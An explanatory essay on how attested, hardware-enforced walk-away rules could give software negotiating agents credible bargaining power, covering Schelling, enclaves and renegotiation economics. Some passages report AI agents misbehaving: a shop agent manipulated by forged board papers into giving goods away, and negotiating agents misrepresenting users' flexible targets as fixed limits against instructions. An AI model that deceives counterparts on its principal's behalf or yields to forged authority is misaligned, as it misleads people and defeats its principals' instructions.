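# Attested walk-away commitments as a source of bargaining power

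## How refusing to concede can become bargaining power

An attested walk-away commitment is a rule inside a software agent that makes the agent reject every offer worse than a set price. The agent negotiates for a person or organisation, called the principal, with a counterpart, which may be a person or another agent. The hardware that runs the agent signs a statement, called an attestation, that lets the counterpart check that the rule is there. The commitment is meant to get the principal a better price, since a counterpart who knows that a seller's agent cannot go lower has a reason to stop asking.

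The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. The practice of sending software to haggle is more recent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week marketplace in the company's San Francisco office, agents running on its Claude language models traded the belongings of 69 employees. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and no human stepped in once trading had begun, even to approve a sale. Each agent's instructions included the prices its employee had given in an interview beforehand. Anthropic describes no way for a counterpart to check those prices.

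### A good worth $60 to one side and $100 to the other

Suppose a seller owns a good worth $60 to her and meets a buyer to whom it is worth $100. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each is still better off dealing than not. A reservation price is a fact about a party's situation, usually set by the outside option, which is what the party gets if this negotiation fails. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models as bargaining agents, tells each agent in its prompt what its reservation price is and that it can always trade with the market at that price if the bargaining fails. The seller's outside option here could be a dealer who pays $60. If the dealer raised his offer to $70, her reservation price would rise to $70 whether or not she told anyone.

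At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. These gains always add up to $40, which is the surplus. The price only determines how the surplus is divided. At $70 the seller gets $10 and the buyer $30, and at $95 the seller gets $35 and the buyer $5. If they fail to agree, both fall back on their outside options and the $40 is lost. This is an impasse, a failure to reach a deal when some price would have left both better off. If the good were worth only $50 to the buyer, failing to agree would not be an impasse, because no price would benefit both.

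So both sides would accept any price between $60 and $100, but the figures alone do not determine which one they will agree on. At $80, the buyer knows that the seller would have accepted $75 rather than lose the sale, and the seller knows that the buyer would have paid $85. Every other price in the range has the same problem, because at least one side would have retreated from it and the other side knows this. As Schelling put it, "There is no resting place." Each side relies on a guess about what the other will accept, and that depends in turn on the other's guess about the first side. The bargaining ends when one side concedes because it thinks the other will not.

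Game theorists call this a game with many equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which each side does as well as it can, given what it expects of the other. If both expect $83, the buyer has no reason to offer more and the seller has no reason to hold out for more, but the same is true of $64. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, stresses that anything in the setting or its history that draws both sides' attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it, and so to play it. An even split at $80 probably draws some attention in this way. The 1956 essay instead examines what a negotiator can do before talks begin.

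### How a buyer makes his limit true

Schelling's example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Each side knows everything about the other, so the buyer can't mislead the seller about what the house is worth to him. He can still announce that he is firmly resolved to pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has little reason to believe him, because if the seller holds out for $18,000, the buyer gains $2,000 by giving in. Myerson calls this a general credibility problem. If a threat is useful only for influencing someone else's choice, the person who made it has no reason to carry it out once that choice is made.

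A true statement is easier to prove than a false one. A doctor can confirm that a person is healthy, and a firm can document its costs with audited books, but no comparable evidence exists for a limit that isn't real. A buyer who wants the seller to believe that their limit is $16,000 should therefore make that their real limit.

If the buyer values the house because it is near his business, he could move the business, so that the house really would be worth only $16,000 to him. This would convince the seller but gain the buyer nothing, because he would have destroyed the value he hoped to keep.

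Schelling's better device is an enforceable, recorded bet with a third party, in which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. The house is worth $20,000 to him, so at any price *p* up to $16,000 he gains 20,000 − *p*, which is at least $4,000. Above $16,000 he gains only 15,000 − *p*, which is a loss. He would now rather walk away than pay $16,001, and he can show the seller why. The seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale, and Schelling expects him to accept unless he is so angry that he keeps the house out of spite. If he accepts, the buyer forfeits nothing. A $3,000 forfeit would be too small, because the buyer would still gain at any price below $17,000 and the seller could hold out for nearly that much.

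The buyer wins here by having less room to manoeuvre, although people ordinarily expect the advantage to go to the party with more room, or to the richer or cleverer one. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he had this idea as a graduate student, then saw it continually in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations before he wrote it up. In one of his cases, union officials want $2 but expect management to offer $1.60. They persuade their members that accepting much less than $2 would prove the negotiators incompetent, so management faces people who would lose their posts by conceding. A government can do something similar when it negotiates under a law and the other side can see that the legislature will not meet in time to change it.

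### What the commitment needs in order to work

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Schelling's more practical conditions are that the commitment is irrevocable and that the counterpart sees and understands it.

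Suppose the seller of the $60 good sends an agent that refuses everything under $95. If she can switch the rule off at any moment, and the buyer knows it, he can offer $70 and wait. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper to their Nobel prize, makes the general point that easily reversed commitments will not bring large concessions. The house buyer's bet may have the same weakness, since the seller might pay the third party to release the buyer from it.

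Now suppose that she cannot switch the rule off, but the buyer cannot see it. He offers $70 in good faith, the agent refuses, he mistakes the refusal for haggling, and the sale may well fail. Schelling calls such a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility. Much the same happens if the buyer's side can see the rule but cannot interpret it, as with a simple purchasing program that never bids above $80 and has no step for reading the other side's proofs.

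The threshold must also let the counterpart gain from a deal. If a seller's rule is to refuse everything under $105, the rule meets all three conditions, but the seller sells nothing to a buyer who values the good at $100. One of the standing risks Schelling lists for this tactic is that a negotiator may fix a position the other side cannot meet.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change a party's incentives, usually through a penalty, from "hard" ones, which remove an option altogether. The bet on the house is soft, so its force depends on the size of the forfeit. A rule in code that cannot return "accept" below $95 is hard, so the buyer does not need to work out how much breaking it would hurt the seller.

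### Why a software agent fits the argument

Schelling gave the use of a bargaining agent its own place among the things that make commitment easier. An agent can carry instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and the other side can see that they are. One of his versions of the house purchase works this way. A board of directors authorises its agent to pay $16,000 and not a cent more, the directors cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows all of this. Another version is a messenger who carries an offer so far from his principal that no new orders can reach him before time runs out. (An agent can also help by having incentives of its own. An insurance company threatens to go to court more convincingly than a private driver does, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.)

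The essay could not supply a dependable way of making such a commitment. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal method of binding themselves. Most methods were ambiguous, unsure or only occasionally available, so who could commit, and how, depended mainly on institutions. For example, a human agent with a limit of $95 can telephone the office to get it changed, or can turn out to have had more authority than he admitted.

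In theory, software changes both halves of the problem. A short piece of fixed code, the acceptance rule, can decide whether to accept an offer while a separate language model talks to the buyer, so persuading the model doesn't change the decision. The seller can also show the buyer the code. Dafoe and colleagues name trusted hardware, cryptographic protocols and "smart contracts" (contracts written as programs that carry out their own terms) among the tools that let people delegate commitments to non-human entities.

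*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) describes a design of this kind. Each agent runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a hardware-isolated part of the processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. At the start, the agents exchange attestation reports containing hashes (short fingerprints) of their code and check the hashes against a public registry. The paper reports that this takes 45 milliseconds per session. If that figure is typical, the delay will not deter people from using such checks.

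Without proof, a claim to be firm is only talk, and language models make such claims whether or not their principals mean them. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models and counted how often an agent presented its user's flexible preference to the counterpart as a fixed constraint. This happened in 2.92% of runs when the user existed only as written instructions, and in 17.35% when a simulated user took part in the conversation. One user explained that his figure was "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned his agent against making up a tougher limit, but the agent still presented the figure to the counterpart as non-negotiable. The tactic correlated only weakly with payouts (a median correlation of 0.08). Schelling's conditions would predict roughly this result for a limit that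 nobody can check, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

### A limit that exists and a limit that someone chose

A seller who proves her reservation price by showing the dealer's written offer reveals a fact that was already true before she met the buyer. A seller who proves a committed threshold has created the fact she proves, because she was free to sell at $94 until she loaded the rule. Schelling wrote that the ordinary bargainer *asserts* his reservation price, while the one who can bind himself *makes* it. He added that commitments change the "true" reservation prices for all practical purposes (the quotation marks are his).

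The lowest price a seller has committed to accept can differ from the lowest price worth accepting. Treating them as the same is fair enough for predicting the next offer, but for most other purposes they need separate names. For example, one seller's agent refuses everything under $95, though she still values the good at $60. A second seller has no such rule but has a dealer's offer of $95. A buyer who values the good at $100 sees the same refusals from both and can't buy from either for less than $95. At that price, the first seller gains $35, while the second gets only what the dealer would have paid.

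The two cases also differ if the good is worth only $90 to the buyer. The second seller sends him away and nobody loses anything, since no price suited both. The committed seller's agent also sends him away, but any price between $60 and $90 would have left both sides better off, so $30 of surplus is lost. The committed seller, unlike the second, would have wanted to accept an offer of $89. Only she has a motive to bypass her own agent, which is why irrevocability is a problem only for her.

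The *Device-Native* design lets an agent prove cryptographically that an offered price lies within its private limits without disclosing them. However, the proof cannot show whether the limits the user entered match what the good is worth to her or are stricter.

The distinction also matters for profitability checks, which firms may add to their negotiating agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, suggests that these checks may act as credible commitments, a conjecture it leaves for later testing. A check that blocks only loss-making sales would set the seller's threshold at $60, where she would have stopped anyway. It would protect her from a careless agent but would not win her more of the surplus. To work like Schelling's bet, the check would have to require a profit margin.

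All of this assumes that the commitment holds, but code that refuses $94 does not by itself stop the seller from selling the good some other way. Even a binding commitment does not guarantee a gain. Schelling's house buyer wins only if the seller has not already bound himself to $19,000, and if both have bound themselves, there is no sale. The counterpart may also object to the method. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that AI assistants can make verifiable commitments that help people cooperate, but that commitment can also be a tool of coercion. The principal also has to decide whether she wants such an agent at all, since the rule costs her $34 if the best offer is $94.

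## What an attestation proves about an agent's walk-away rule

Suppose the buyer offers $90 for the $60 good and the seller's agent, whose threshold is $95, refuses. The buyer wants to know whether the agent's code could have accepted. The hardware can give him good evidence about the code, but much less about what the seller might do without it.

### One refusal from start to finish

The seller's programmer writes the acceptance rule as ordinary code, outside the language model that talks to the buyer. The simplest rule takes a price and returns "accept" if the price is at least 95 and "refuse" otherwise.

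Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, built the simulated counterparts for their bargaining test along these lines. A formula chooses what the counterpart does, and only then does a language model put the choice into words. The probability that a simulated seller accepts a price *p* has the form

**1**{*p* ≥ *r*} × σ(*g*)

where *r* is the seller's reservation price. The first factor is 1 if the price reaches *r* and 0 if it doesn't. The second lies between 0 and 1 and depends on such things as the seller's urgency, the time left and how fast the other side has conceded. All the give and take is in the second factor, and below *r* it is multiplied by zero. A committed threshold puts 95 in the place of *r*.

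The seller then loads the rule into an enclave. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. As the program loads, the enclave computes a hash of it, called the measurement. Changing the 95 in the code to 94 changes the measurement.

Next, the buyer generates a random number, called a challenge, and sends it. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement, the challenge and anything else the program submits. Here the program should submit the buyer's offer, the agent's reply and the public half of a signing key. Without the challenge, the seller could show the buyer an old document, signed for a program that she has since deleted.

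The buyer checks the signature against a key published by the hardware's maker or the cloud provider. He then builds the program from its published source code, hashes the result and compares the hash with the measurement in the attestation. If they match, he has the source code of the program that ran and can check it for the walk-away figure of 95.

So far he has evidence about only one program. The seller might be running another with a threshold of $70 and could sign a deal through that one. The signing key prevents this because the enclave generates the private half internally and never releases it, and the two sides agree that only a contract signed with it counts as a sale. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) similarly recommends that an agent that signs payments never hold a long-lived key in its own memory. The key can instead sit in an enclave behind a policy engine, a program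 that tests each request against set rules. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes four fixed checks that a request must pass before it reaches the signing hardware. A request for a tool that the operator has not listed fails in under a millisecond, without a call to the language model, and the agent cannot change the list.

At $90, then, the rule returns "refuse" and the enclave signs nothing. The buyer can see that $94 would fail in the same way and that $95 would succeed. (Whether the seller could still hand over the good without the key is a question of exclusivity, the condition that she can deal only through this agent.)

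### Why an instruction in a prompt is not enough

It would be much easier to tell the language model never to accept less than $95. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows how such instructions can fail. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, setting prices and dealing with customers over Slack. Anthropic reported that in the first phase, staff talked the agent into providing numerous discount codes and several free items, including a tungsten cube. After an employee questioned the discounts, the agent announced a plan to eliminate the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

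For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added a second agent as "CEO", which issued the rule "No pricing under 50% margin." The rule was a price floor in plain language, with the CEO to enforce it. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO still approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

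Wall Street Journal journalists tested both versions in their newsroom and did more damage. According to the Journal's account, carried by To Vima, one of them cited an invented company rule and the first version cut every price to zero. Another presented the supervised version with forged board papers suspending the CEO agent's authority, and after the two agents talked, everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested the conversation had grown too long for the model to keep track of its goals. They also said the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use, so the episode does not show the best a prompt can do.

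More recent models keep to a stated limit very well when the other side only haggles. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues put 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each, with the reservation price in the prompt as a hard limit. In 600 of each model's negotiations, no price suited both sides. Twelve models closed no deals in these cases, and the thirteenth closed one. Serious violations of any kind, such as an offer beyond the limit or an invalid move, occurred in at most 2.06% of a model's negotiations, and seven models had none. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had found more lapses in older models. Depending on the model, sellers went below cost in 0.31% to 7.91% of cases and buyers went over budget in 0.36% to 11.76%. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the trend is encouraging. However, the counterparts in *TERMS-Bench* follow a formula,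 and even the most aggressive ones don't use forged documents such as fake board papers.

Even if the seller's model would never give way, she still has no commitment, because the buyer can't see that it wouldn't. She could run the prompt inside an enclave and attest to it, but this would prove only that she gave the instruction. One of the journalists needed more than 140 messages to persuade the shop agent, and a buyer who might save $34 by getting the price down from $95 to $61 has a reason to be as patient. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) starts from the same difficulty. Confidential hardware cannot directly control what an agent does, so the paper's system adds a tamper-proof engine that restricts which functions the agent may call and which values, such as a price, it may pass to them.

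### From a safety filter to a price rule

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does much of what the seller needs, although for another purpose. People who use an agent online cannot tell whether its developer runs the guardrail, or safety filter, that he advertises. To address this, the developer puts an open-source guardrail into an enclave on Amazon's cloud, together with a wrapper program that passes the agent's inputs and outputs through it. The enclave measures both. The developer then loads his own agent, which stays private and unmeasured. When a user asks for proof, the hardware signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply.

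To test the checks, the researchers altered a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification caught every change. They report an average latency overhead of 34%, although the four measurements in their table range from about 25% to 38% and average nearer 30%. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and checking it about 5. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, roughly 18 times the price of a small one that could run the agent without an enclave, but an hour of it is a minor expense when there is $40 to divide.

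Jin and colleagues warn against advertising an attestation as proof of safety. The guardrail can make mistakes, and the content filter in their experiments recognised only 54% of unsafe material. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail to find a way past it, then attach a valid proof to misleading advice.

Most of this warning does not apply to a price rule. Comparing a price with $95 has no error rate, and no wording will get a price of $90 past the check. The content filter was a language model that the wrapper called over the internet, so the attestation covered the code that made the call but not the model. A price comparison can run entirely inside the enclave, wherever the negotiating model runs.

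The agent itself is unmeasured, and if a flaw in the wrapper lets it run commands inside the enclave, it can bypass the guardrail. In a negotiation, it could then call the signing function directly. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting the agent only as text prompts, which cannot execute. The buyer must also trust the rest of the enclave, which in their system includes a Linux kernel and all the software the wrapper depends on. Few people would review all that to buy a $100 good. Jin and colleagues expect casual users to rely on a community's judgment of which guardrails are sound, and walk-away rules would probably need standard templates for the same reason. The buyer must also trust the cloud provider to measure the code correctly, which would create a conflict of interest if Amazon were both the provider and the seller.

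The guardrail proof also has a gap that better engineering would not close. It covers a reply that already exists, but the buyer wants to know whether anything will sign at $90 tomorrow, and fifty attested refusals today would not settle that. That assurance has to come from the exclusive signing key. Proof-of-guardrail has no equivalent because its users want the guardrail to hold and so don't need one. But once a buyer has offered $94, both he and the seller would be happy to see the price rule fail.

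### Caps that protect the principal

A limit in code can be worth having even if no counterpart ever sees it. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model of an inventor who must reveal an idea to sell it, although a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Both sides send agents into an enclave, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the agents bargain. If both accept, the buyer gets the idea and the inventor gets the money. If either agent exits or an agreed time runs out, the enclave deletes the session.

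Suppose the idea is worth $100 to the buyer, and the inventor could make $20 from it on her own. Under the model's assumption that the two sides split the remaining $80 equally, the price is $60. In general, the inventor receives a share θ = (1 + α)/2 of the idea's value, where α is the fraction she could earn without the buyer. Here α is 0.2 and θ is 0.6.

Stephenson and colleagues then let the agents make mistakes. The buyer's agent means to offer $60 but adds a random error that averages zero. If the offer falls below $60, it misses the acceptance threshold of the inventor's agent, which rejects it, and the sale is lost. If the offer is above $60, the buyer's budget cap limits how much he can overpay. The researchers put the value of ideas on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculate, for θ = 0.6, how large the errors can become before the buyer stops gaining on average. The limit is 0.4 without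 a budget cap and 0.6 with one.

The cap in this calculation equals what the idea is worth to the buyer, so it blocks only purchases that he would regret. For the $60 good, the equivalent limits are a cap of $100 for the buyer's agent and a floor of $60 for the seller's. Neither limit takes anything from the other side except the chance to profit from a malfunction. Spending limits for agents are generally meant to prevent losses of this kind. *APEX* (2026) reports experiments in which a coded spending policy reduced an agent's total payments by 27.3%. The policy blocked requests that would have broken the budget, so only just over half succeeded.

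An appendix to *NDAI* considers using a stricter budget to bargain for a lower price. If the buyer's agent could pay no more than $40 for the $100 idea, an inventor with a $20 fallback might accept $40 instead of $60. But the buyer would then get nothing from any inventor whose fallback was above $40. The inventor could also respond to the stricter budget by revealing only part of the idea.

The same code can protect a principal or commit her, depending on the limit it sets and who can change that limit. People who want protection also want an override. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that agents' wallets have spending caps, time limits and emergency revocation. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents' payments, requires a human to authorise any change that broadens what an agent may do. Such controls make sense if the danger is a runaway agent, but an override ruins a commitment,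 which has to be irrevocable. The attestation looks equally valid with or without an override, so the buyer has to search the code for one.

### What the buyer still has to check

The buyer should first make sure that the enclave has measured the number as well as the rule. If the $95 minimum is in a settings file that the seller loads later, along with her private agent, the measurement covers only "refuse anything below the threshold," and the same attestation would fit a threshold of $95 or $61. The programmer can avoid this by writing the number into the measured code, or by having the program copy it into the document that the hardware signs. The buyer also needs to see every rule that applies. *AESP* approves an action if any one of the agent's policies permits it, so a temporary policy could let the agent sell at $70 despite a $95 minimum.

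Updates are harder to rule out. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall*, a paper on using enclaves to make agents forget what they have learned, that commitment through inspected source code can fail when someone can modify the code after the inspection. A new version would have a new measurement, which a buyer would notice if he asked for a fresh attestation. But the seller still would not be bound if she could load a version with a $70 floor whenever she liked. The signing key must therefore be available only to the version the buyer checked.

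Rollback is the same problem with an older version of the program. The seller may have raised her floor from $80 to $95 last week and kept a copy of the earlier program. If that copy can still use the key, she can restart it. To prevent anyone from replaying an approved signing request, *Hardware Keystores* relies on a counter that only goes up. A similar counter could retire old versions of a price rule. The hardware can also fail. Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by watching timing and memory use.

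Most rules will have an expiry date, because a seller who has misjudged the market does not want to be stuck with the good forever. If her floor lasts until noon on Friday, a buyer who can wait until Saturday may do better to say nothing and come back. He also needs to know whether the enclave will destroy the key at noon, as the *NDAI* design deletes its session, or carry on selling with no floor. If the program takes the time from the seller's own machine, she can end the commitment early by changing the clock.

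The rule must also cover more than the price. A contract at $95 with a $20 refund passes a test for "at least 95", though the seller ends up with $75. Free delivery or credit towards a later purchase can also leave the seller with less and still pass. Something similar happened, unplanned, in Project Vend. While discounts fell, the supervising agent tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and Anthropic points out that both meant giving up the revenue entirely. An acceptance rule can block such terms if it allows only contracts that follow a fixed template listing the good, the price and the delivery date, with no other terms. It cannot stop the seller from giving the buyer $20 in cash afterwards.

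## Whether the principal can go around its own agent

An attestation can prove that the seller's agent will keep refusing $80, but not that the seller herself will. After the agent turns the buyer away, she could start a second agent with a lower threshold, or phone him and offer the good herself, without changing the attested code. The two sides may have agreed that only a contract signed with the agent's key counts as a sale, but they can drop that agreement as soon as both would rather trade without it.

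### Working backwards from a refusal

Suppose the buyer has declined to pay $95 and the agent has declined to take less. The seller still has a good that is worth $60 to her and that she knows is worth $100 to the buyer. She will want to return and negotiate in person if she can, because any price above $60 is better for her than no sale. She and the buyer would then bargain as if she had never committed to anything. The price could be anywhere between $60 and $100, but suppose both expect to split the surplus evenly, at $80.

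The buyer gains $5 if he accepts $95, but $20 if he waits for the seller to call. So he waits, she calls, and they trade at the price they would have reached without the agent. The threshold has no effect, even though the code ran exactly as attested.

Waiting may cost the buyer something. If he expects a price *p* later and waiting costs him *c*, he accepts a threshold *t* only if

100 − *t* ≥ 100 − *p* − *c*, which means *t* ≤ *p* + *c*.

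With *p* at $80 and *c* at $4, the seller can get $84 but not $95. For $95, waiting would have to cost him at least $15. The threshold would also hold if coming back cost the seller more than the $20 she would gain by it, since she would then stay away. (If the buyer is merely unsure whether she can come back, he has to weigh the odds, a case taken up with two-sided commitments.)

*Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2001) models a seller who bargains through an intermediary, who can interrupt talks with the buyer to renegotiate his contract with the seller. Because the interruption takes time, the seller keeps part of the advantage of using an intermediary. In the model, she always gains something by delegating if the players are patient enough, though she gains less in a market where people can search efficiently for other partners. A seller whose agent is software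 may not face the same delay, because she can start a second agent while the first is still negotiating.

### Paying the third party to let go

Schelling saw that his own example had this weakness. His house buyer has promised a third party $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. The seller can offer the third party, say, $100 to release the buyer from the promise, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party would get nothing from a sale at $16,000, so he is better off taking the $100. The buyer is then again free to pay up to $20,000, and the seller knows it.

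The forfeit fails because it only transfers money from one person to another, and the people involved can agree to cancel the transfer. Schelling contrasts this with a real cost, which no agreement can cancel. A bet therefore binds the buyer only to the extent that the third party is hard to reach or persuade. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that getting them all to release the buyer would cost too much.

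In a footnote, Schelling imagines a more elaborate arrangement, adapted here to the $60 good. A finance company pays the seller $34 today for the right to collect $35 from her when she sells. She would now lose money on any sale below $95. At $95 she breaks even on the sale and keeps the $34, while the company makes $1. But the buyer can refuse to buy unless the company gives up most of its claim, and the company would rather accept a small payment than get nothing. Schelling's remedy is to use a company that specialises in such contracts and would lose its business if it ever renegotiated one.

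### Secret contracts and contracts that can change

Later economists distinguished two doubts about a hired negotiator. The counterpart may be unable to see the negotiator's contract, or he may see it and suspect that the principal and the negotiator will rewrite it.

In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) found that hiring an agent on secret terms does not change the equilibrium outcomes when the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of managing the agent. Katz thought that these conditions would typically fail, and that terms meant only to motivate an agent or share risk could then commit the agent as a side effect.

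*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which secrecy is less damaging. A proposer can offer a split that gives him $5 and the responder $1, or the reverse. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person takes the $1. She could instead hire an agent whom she pays only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. If the proposer can read the contract, he makes the high offer.

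If he can see only that she has hired someone, his choice depends on how likely he thinks the agent is to be tough. The high offer gives him $1 for certain, while the low offer gives him $5 if the agent is soft and nothing if the agent is tough. He should make the high offer only if he thinks the agent is at least 80% likely to be tough. Koçkesen and Ok argue that he has reason to think so, because a responder is unlikely to pay for an agent who plays as she would have. The argument is weaker if the agent is a program that costs almost nothing to run.

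Attestation lets the buyer read the acceptance rule, so the rule is no longer secret. But Koçkesen and Ok assume that nobody rewrites the contract once the game has begun, and an attestation gives the buyer no reason to believe that this assumption holds.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain why rewriting the contract is so damaging. To illustrate their argument with the $60 good, suppose the buyer can offer only $70 or $95, and the seller has promised a broker $12 if she sells. At $70 she would gain $10 and owe $12, so she refuses. At $95 she gains $35 and keeps $23 after paying the broker. If nobody can change the contract, the buyer offers $95.

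Now suppose the seller and the broker can change the contract at any time, and the buyer offers $70. Under the old contract there is no sale, and neither of them gains anything. If they cut the broker's fee to $5, the seller accepts the offer and each of them gains $5. Both prefer this, so they rewrite the contract. The buyer offers $70 because he knows they will.

The same reasoning applies to any such contract. To influence the buyer, the contract must make the seller refuse an offer that she and the broker would jointly gain by accepting. If the buyer makes that offer, the seller and broker both have a reason to cancel the contract. So a contract that its parties can renegotiate without friction gives no commitment. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, reached this conclusion for a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep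 a competitor out of its market. When the firm and its workers have the same information, the contract does not keep the competitor out.

Some commitment can survive if the principal and agent have different information. In the broker example, suppose the broker never learns what the buyer offered. If the seller reports an offer of $70 and asks for a lower fee, he can't tell whether the report is true, because she would also gain from a lower fee at $95. If he believes the offer was $95, he insists on his $12. The seller then cannot profitably sell at $70, and a buyer who understands this offers $95. Gerratana and Koçkesen prove that such an outcome can be an equilibrium in their bargaining game, although in another simple game they find that renegotiation removes the commitment even when the third party is uninformed.

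This exception would be difficult to use alongside attestation. It depends on the third party being unable to verify the offer, but the attested agent signs a record of each offer it receives. The seller could show the broker the signed record of the $70 offer and get her lower fee, so the evidence that convinces the buyer about the agent's rule would also help the seller escape that rule.

Dewatripont found that his firm's contract can still deter a competitor to some degree if the firm or its workers have private information. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, consider principals who announce their contracts publicly but can always renegotiate them in secret, much like a seller who attests one agent and may have another. The agents in their model have private information about themselves. Whether the announcement commits anyone depends on how each side's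 best action changes with the other's, and on whether those actions help or harm the other side. Corts and Neher (2003), in *Credible Delegation*, find that a principal can commit herself by delegating to firms, even if the contracts are secret or renegotiable, but only if she uses several separately owned firms. Before accepting her terms, each firm then has to consider what she might renegotiate with the others.

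Cai and Cont's *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (2001) sums up this literature as showing that secrecy and renegotiation limit the commitment without eliminating it. That is probably too hopeful for software. In these models, commitment survives because the principal needs the consent of people or firms who may be hard to convince. A seller who uses her own program has no agent with a fee to protect, and she can replace or copy the program without asking anyone. Schlegel and Sun raise a similar worry about agents that promise to forget information, since software could keep hidden copies of it unless some technology prevents this.

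### Revoking an agent's authority

The common law of agency governs people who act for others in England, the United States and many other countries. Under it, a principal can generally withdraw an agent's authority at any time, even if she has promised not to or the appointment says it is "irrevocable". She may owe the agent damages for breaking her promise, but he can no longer act for her once he knows of the withdrawal.

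The seller may not need to revoke anything, because appointing an agent to sell a good does not normally stop the owner from selling it herself. Some estate agents' contracts require the owner to pay the commission no matter who finds the buyer. This makes going around the agent more expensive, but only by the amount of the commission.

The main exception is authority given as security. Suppose the seller borrows $60 and gives the lender the power to sell the good and repay himself from the proceeds. She cannot withdraw that power while she owes the money, because it exists to protect the lender.

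This would be a poor way to support a $95 threshold. A lender who is owed $60 is repaid in full at $70, so he has no reason of his own to hold out for more. He can also give up his power if the seller and the buyer offer him enough. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) observe in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that courts do not typically interfere when the parties to a contract agree to replace it. And a program is not a legal person and cannot be owed a debt, so a person or company would have to hold the security.

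### Closing the other routes to a sale

The agent's threshold binds the seller only if she gives up her other ways of selling. The most direct method is to put the good under the control of the agent's key. If a digital asset changes owners only when a particular key signs, she can transfer it to the key inside the enclave, after which she can no longer sell it herself. For a physical good, she could use an escrow company, which would hold the good and release it only against a contract signed by the agent.

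Escrow companies commonly also release property when both sides ask them to. The seller would have to exclude this option, because both sides would ask for release at $80. Even then, the buyer might pay the company to cooperate, since it is in the same position as Schelling's third party. The seller also bears the company's fees and cannot use the good while it is in escrow. If the enclave fails and holds the only copy of the key, she may lose a digital asset permanently.

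A buyer has more trouble binding himself this way. If he locks $65 under his agent's key, the seller learns that the agent can pay $65, but not that the buyer has no money elsewhere. The seller of a unique good only has to lock up that good, while a buyer would have to lock up everything he could spend or borrow.

Locking the good also doesn't prevent side deals. The seller could promise the buyer a cash refund, which no acceptance rule can stop, or sign a contract now to sell him the good for $80 when the lock ends. The buyer would need to trust such promises or be able to enforce them, so if a rule made them void, only people who trust each other could make these deals.

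A time lock stops the principal from going around its agent only until a set date. Schelling mentions the time lock on bank vaults as a defence against threats, because threatening someone who cannot open the vault achieves little. In the earlier calculation, if the buyer expects to pay $80 after the lock ends and waiting costs him $4, the lock supports a price of $84. The lock works better when he needs the good before that date. The seller has to wait too, and if the dealer withdraws his $60 offer meanwhile, she may be left with a good that is worth less to her than before.

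Alternatively, she could post a bond that she forfeits if she sells below $95. The bond must be at least $35, since a sale just under $95 gains her almost that much. With a $20 bond, she would still profit from any price above $80. If a person receives the forfeited money, the buyer can pay that person to waive the claim. Software can avoid this by destroying the deposit, which makes the forfeit a real cost rather than a transfer to someone else, as it is in Schelling.

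Someone must also detect the forbidden sale, and a buyer who has saved $15 has no reason to report it. The bond could give him one by paying him the $35 if he proves that he paid only $80. The seller would then be foolish to sell to him at that price unless she could keep him from getting proof. The bond ties up $35 of her money for the sake of a $60 good, and a mistake could trigger the forfeit.

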